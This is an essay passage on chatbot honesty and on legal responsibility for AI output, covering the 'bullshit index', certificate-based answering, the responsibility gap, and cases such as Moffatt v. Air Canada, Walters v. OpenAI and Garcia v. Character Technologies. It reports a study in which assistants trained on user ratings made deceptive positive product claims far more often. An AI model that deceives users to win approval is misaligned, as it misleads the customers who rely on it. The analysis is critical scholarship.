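Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), tried to measure indifference directly with a "bullshit index":

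index = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a statement, y is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells her that it is false, and r is the correlation between them over many statements. Suppose a shopping assistant gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 to four claims about a suitcase:

| What it tells the customer | Correlation | Index |
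|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 1 | 0 |
| False, false, true, true | −1 | 0 |
| True, false, true, false | 0 | 1 |

The assistant in the second row misleads the customer about everything and still scores 0, because its statements depend on what it internally represents as true. The index uses Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit, so a model with a low score can still be dishonest.

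In a simulated marketplace, Liang and colleagues trained assistants on ratings from users who hadn't yet found out how well a product served them. When an assistant had no information about a feature, the share of replies that made a deceptive positive claim about it rose from 20.9% before this training to 84.5% afterwards. Such results are evidence of insincerity for someone who takes a model's word. They also matter to someone who reads the model as an instrument, because they show that its output can fail to match the information it holds, and that the same question might get a different answer when less is at stake.

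### Answering only with a certificate

Honesty wouldn't be enough if the model had no good grounds for its answer. Suppose a citizen asks a reliable chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that when the stakes are this high, a system may answer with a flat yes or no only if it can produce a certificate of entitlement that an auditor can check and members of the public can contest.

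The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that asserting a mathematical claim requires a construction that proves it. On his view, nobody may assert "P or not P" merely because one of them must be the case. Jülich's system therefore has three outputs: it asserts the claim if the certificates license only a yes, denies it if they license only a no, and answers "Undetermined" if they conflict or there are none. "Undetermined" doesn't mean that there is no fact of the matter, since the secretary either took the money or didn't.

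In Jülich's example, a committee has found that payments bought favourable lease terms, and the system counts corruption as serious above a threshold of $500,000. The citizen can accept the finding and still ask why the threshold is $500,000, which the institutions that set it have to defend. The certificate records how the system applied the threshold, whereas a bare "no" from an ordinary chatbot would have hidden that choice.

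This differs from training a model to answer only above a confidence threshold, which a developer can lower from 90% to 75% to get more answers. Jülich denies that "Undetermined" can be tuned this way. A lottery ticket holder has no certificate for "My ticket lost" until the result is announced, however unlikely the ticket is to win.

The price is that the system must sometimes decline to answer. Jülich proves this with a short argument:

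1. Suppose the system says yes only with a certificate that establishes the claim, and no only with one that refutes it.
2. Suppose it also gives one of these verdicts in every case within its scope.
3. Then anyone could settle any such case by running the system and reading the certificate, so the system is a general procedure for deciding the question.
4. So where no such procedure is available, a system that meets the first condition can't guarantee a verdict in every case.

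The harm done by requiring certificates depends on how many true answers lack them. Suppose a chatbot would get 950 of 1,000 questions right and can certify 600 of its answers, all of them correct. Requiring certificates would prevent 50 wrong answers and withhold 350 right ones. That may well be worthwhile for accusations of corruption. A traveller at a station at 23:20 would probably rather have the uncertified answers too, as long as the chatbot marked them as uncertified.

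## Responsibility for what models say, in ethics and in law

If a station clerk tells a traveller the wrong time for her train and she misses it, he owes an explanation to her in particular. Löhr argues that when a chatbot makes the same mistake, there may be nobody who owes her one.

### The speech act responsibility gap

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 described an office lift that learns when people use it. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and an important meeting goes ahead without him. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted or prevented this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since it was installed. Some critics reply that this is simply an accident, and that we shouldn't expect to find someone to blame for every accident. Löhr thinks this reply fails for chatbots. In outline, he argues:

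1. People who assert or promise something take on duties to the particular person they are speaking to.
2. We can't describe what sophisticated chatbots do without saying that they assert and promise things, which implies such duties.
3. The company can't owe the user many of these duties, because it can't control or predict what a learning chatbot will say to her.
4. The chatbot doesn't seem able to owe anyone anything.
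5. So nobody is answerable to the user for many of the chatbot's assertions and promises.

The duties in the first step are owed to particular people, unlike those in most discussions of AI accidents. A drunk driver answers to the whole community, so even strangers may blame him. But if someone promises to mow your lawn and doesn't, you have a complaint that your neighbours lack.

Löhr tests the third step with Alexa 2.0, an imaginary assistant whose manual warns that it may need a year to learn its owner's habits. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her the apology, since Alexa is only a proxy for purchases. Löhr thinks the proxy account fails in three other cases:

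- Alexa tells her that the sun is shining, and it isn't.
- She tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six, and comes home to cold food.
- Alexa promises to buy a new product when it comes out, but doesn't. Amazon can check whether the program works, but can't find out why Alexa didn't place the order.

Amazon can reply each time that the device isn't defective, because it is still learning. If the errors went on long enough, Amazon would be liable for selling a defective product. But Löhr points out that Amazon would then have broken its own promise about the product, not Alexa's promise to the owner.

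The case of the sun is more convincing than the other two. A restaurant can't dismiss a complaint by explaining that the waiter is still in training. It owes the diner her meal even if it never learns why he forgot the order. If Amazon sells a device to run ovens and place orders, a warning that the device is still learning may lower what owners can expect, but it is hard to see why it would cancel Amazon's duty altogether. Löhr could answer that the waiter also owes the diner an apology, while Alexa owes its owner nothing similar. That seems right, but it means only that the owner has no second party to complain to.

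The argument also depends on the chatbot continuing to learn after the sale. A typical chatbot's parameters don't change while people use it, and its memory of a user is usually stored text that the company could inspect. The company still can't predict every sentence, but it has more control than Amazon has over Alexa 2.0.

Löhr thinks the gap creates a dilemma. We can deny that chatbots speak, in which case he thinks we have no words for what they do, or we can widen our notion of responsibility to include them. He prefers the second option. But the first isn't as bad as he suggests, because the terms "proto-assertion" and "quasi-assertion" already describe chatbots' outputs without implying all the duties of a human speaker.

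The second option needs more detail, because a new concept of responsibility won't give a chatbot money to compensate anyone, though a new kind of legal entity might. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan by Delaware officials to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Such a firm could presumably own assets and pay compensation, whether or not it could owe anyone an apology.

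### What a company can take on

Product duties alone don't cover every wrong answer. Suppose a rail company guarantees that its chatbot will give the right train time in 98% of cases, and the chatbot does. It then meets its specification even when it gives one traveller the wrong time. She still has a complaint about that answer, and the chatbot's overall accuracy doesn't address it.

Companies may instead try to remove the duty with disclaimers. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, compare several companies' disclaimers with their advertising. Microsoft promised that users of its Bing chatbot would get "an actual answer", but told them to check the facts before acting on it. Google warned that even Gemini's feature for double-checking its answers could make mistakes. A disclaimer can change the responsibility a speaker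 takes on, as "I guess" does when someone tells a traveller a departure time. But a notice that covers every answer doesn't help the traveller decide which ones to doubt. It also doesn't address the harm to someone the chatbot has falsely accused of a crime, who may never have seen the notice.

A duty to correct would do more to close the gap. When the traveller reported the error, the company would have to check it, give her the right time and try to prevent a repetition. It would owe this to her in particular, and could do it without having predicted the original answer. Correction wouldn't help if she had already missed her train, so she would also need a right to compensation. Together, the two seem to cover most of what she could demand from a human clerk's employer, though she still wouldn't get an apology from whoever gave her the wrong time.

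### A chatbot's advice about fares

In a Canadian case, a tribunal imposed such duties without deciding whether a chatbot speaks. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the week. He didn't get the reduction, although an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

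Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission", because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, required Moffatt to prove five things:

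1. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
2. What it represented was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the representation negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. The customer suffered a loss as a result.

Rivers found all five, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

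The ruling attributes the representation to Air Canada, which fits the proxy account. But Rivers thought it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page, so the ruling fits equally well with treating the chatbot as an instrument. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, describes the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) calls it a low-level decision with only a superficial analysis of the problem.

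### Contracts made by software

Contract law had rules for automated dealings before chatbots became common. Suppose the traveller's agent reserves a room with a hotel's booking agent while she and the hotel's staff are asleep. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from people's decision to program and use the machines. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

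The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result doesn't by itself prevent attribution. But another provision protects that person if they couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known that they didn't expect it. If the traveller's agent reserved 400 rooms for one night, the hotel probably couldn't hold her to the booking.

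These rules settle who owes the hotel money without requiring the machine to have intentions. They don't cover what the agent owes its own user. If it promises the traveller to book a room and then doesn't, there may be no contract with the hotel, and she is in the same position as the owner whom Alexa let down.

### Defamation

In *Moffatt*, the person who sued had received the false statement and relied on it, whereas in defamation cases it is usually the person the statement was about who sues. US law makes it harder for public figures to win these cases, because they must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

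*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It wrongly answered that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl was suspicious, and established within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made this up. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Eric Goldman's blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out three grounds:

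- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output to state actual facts. Riehl had seen the disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and the lawsuit was too recent for ChatGPT to know about.
- **Fault.** Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI fell below the standard of a reasonable publisher, and OpenAI had made substantial efforts to reduce such errors.
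- **Damage.** Walters conceded that the output had done him no actual harm.

The first ground comes closest to the question of whether ChatGPT asserted anything, but it concerns what a particular reader would believe. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had argued more broadly that outputs might never count as factual claims because they are "probabilistic". The court didn't need to go that far, and it might have ruled differently if the reader had believed the accusation. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes Walters comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" This is a good reply to the reliance on disclaimers, because a gossip who hedges still spreads the rumour.

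On actual malice, the judge considered what people at OpenAI knew. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known that this output would probably be false. This ground for the ruling did not depend on whether the model internally represented the accusation as false, which researchers who study machine lying would want to know.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth such suits in US courts in June 2026. Both alleged that AI summaries had exaggerated accusations in real documents rather than invented them.

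The following month, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge allowed a stronger case to proceed (Adams, 2026). The activist Robby Starbuck listed 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He alleged that he had been complaining to Google since December 2023, and repeated warnings could help prove that Google knew about the problem. But the judge had to assume at this stage that his allegations were true. Google had also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge took no position on that.

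Starbuck relied partly on supposed admissions by Google's AI that it had given 2,843,917 users false statements about him and was deliberately biased against people whom Google's executives disliked. Google called the first admission unreliable, since most of the complaint was about the AI's falsehoods. But the judge declined to rule out, before the parties had exchanged evidence, that the AI could "review and understand its own programming". The admissions are a weak basis for proving malice. Experiments on introspection give little reason to trust a model's account of its designers' motives, and a chatbot wouldn't normally see other users' conversations. Even a reliable admission would only be evidence of what people at Google knew or intended.

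Another suit against Google, brought by James Keene, concerns AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14 alleging that false claims continued into late September. He says one overview stated that he was serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that didn't say this. He hasn't yet proved his allegations.

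A court in Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in an AI-generated overview that linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the text as Google's own content because the overview made connections that didn't appear in any of the linked sources (Moody, 2026, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*). Google challenged the ruling (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*). In the United States, whether AI output counts as a company's own content matters under Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. The episode summary of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, describes Section 230 as not protecting AI-generated content.

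The words can be Google's in this legal sense even if Google did not assert them in the philosopher's sense. The Munich court mainly needed to distinguish them from other people's words.

### Whether outputs are protected speech

Companies that don't want to be held responsible for their chatbots' words in a defamation case may still want the law to protect those words as speech. The question of protection arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters. She sued the company that ran them, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred her claims.

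In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The chatbot had no such rights because it isn't a person. But the defendants also had to show that its output was speech. She reasoned that the output had to be expressive to count as speech, and she thought the defendants had only compared it with video games and social media without explaining how it was similar in the relevant way.

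Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. Barrett reasoned that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that express a particular view, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. If they ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualify, it is less clear that a person has made such a choice. Conway thought the chatbot's output was more like the second situation, and said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage of the lawsuit.

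The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, summarises it as finding that the outputs aren't protected because they lack human intention, a question the order left open. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, argued that Conway had taken too narrow and dismissive a view of whether output is speech. The parties settled before the case could produce a binding precedent.

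FIRE's side could appeal to users' right to receive speech, much as Collins and Skover do. But a court could protect the output on that ground without deciding that anyone had performed a speech act.

Conway also let product liability claims go ahead where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas its characters expressed. To support the claim that Google had helped bring a dangerous product to market, Garcia alleged that Google employees had raised Bender and colleagues' warning that people take fluent text to express the communicative intent of someone accountable for it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court found this allegation enough to support an inference that Google knew of the defect.

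### Whose state of mind matters

The cases and statutes ask about different people's states of mind, and some don't require anyone to have had a particular one.

| Legal question | Whose state of mind matters |
|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt*) | The customer's, since they must have relied on the statement; the company need only have been careless |
| Contract made by software | Usually nobody's at the time, though what each side could have expected may matter |
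| Defamatory meaning (*Walters*) | A reasonable reader's |
| Actual malice (*Walters*, *Starbuck*) | That of people at the company |
| Protected speech (*Garcia*) | Possibly that of a person who made an expressive choice |
| Defective design (*Garcia*) | Nobody's, if liability is strict |

None of these questions requires a court to find that the model has a communicative intention. Philosophers who disagree about whether chatbots assert things could therefore accept all of these rulings. Free speech law comes closest to their dispute, since the lack of a human choice may count against protecting the output.

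### A legal duty to tell the truth

Lawsuits mostly deal with errors that somebody notices and can trace to a loss. Wachter and colleagues worry more about what they call careless speech, which includes confident answers with small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or one-sided sources. Each answer may do little harm, but they think such answers could gradually damage science, education and shared knowledge.

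They searched EU law for a duty to tell the truth and found only limited ones, mostly for particular sectors, professions or state institutions. The most promising precedent they found was a German Federal Court of Justice ruling that made Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Software generates those suggestions, as it does a chatbot's output. They propose a new duty on providers to reduce careless speech by aligning models with reliable sources and drawing on a wider, more representative range of them. The public would help decide how to do this through open, democratic processes.

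The duty concerns how a company builds its models, so it doesn't require a model to believe or intend anything. It also can't sensibly require every answer to be true, because, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, removing all errors would take something like a complete and widely accepted body of knowledge. Training on checked answers has since made models less like the "incidental truth tellers" they described, but on contested subjects there may be no agreed answer to check against. A provider would then have to choose between representing many sources and following the most reliable ones, and a regulator who could penalise the wrong choice would have considerable power over what models may say.

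Such a duty would not close Löhr's gap, because the provider would owe it to the public and not to the traveller who got the wrong time. It would help more with mistakes she never discovers. If a chatbot slightly misleads her about her right to a refund, she may not apply for one, and she can't demand a correction to an answer she still believes.
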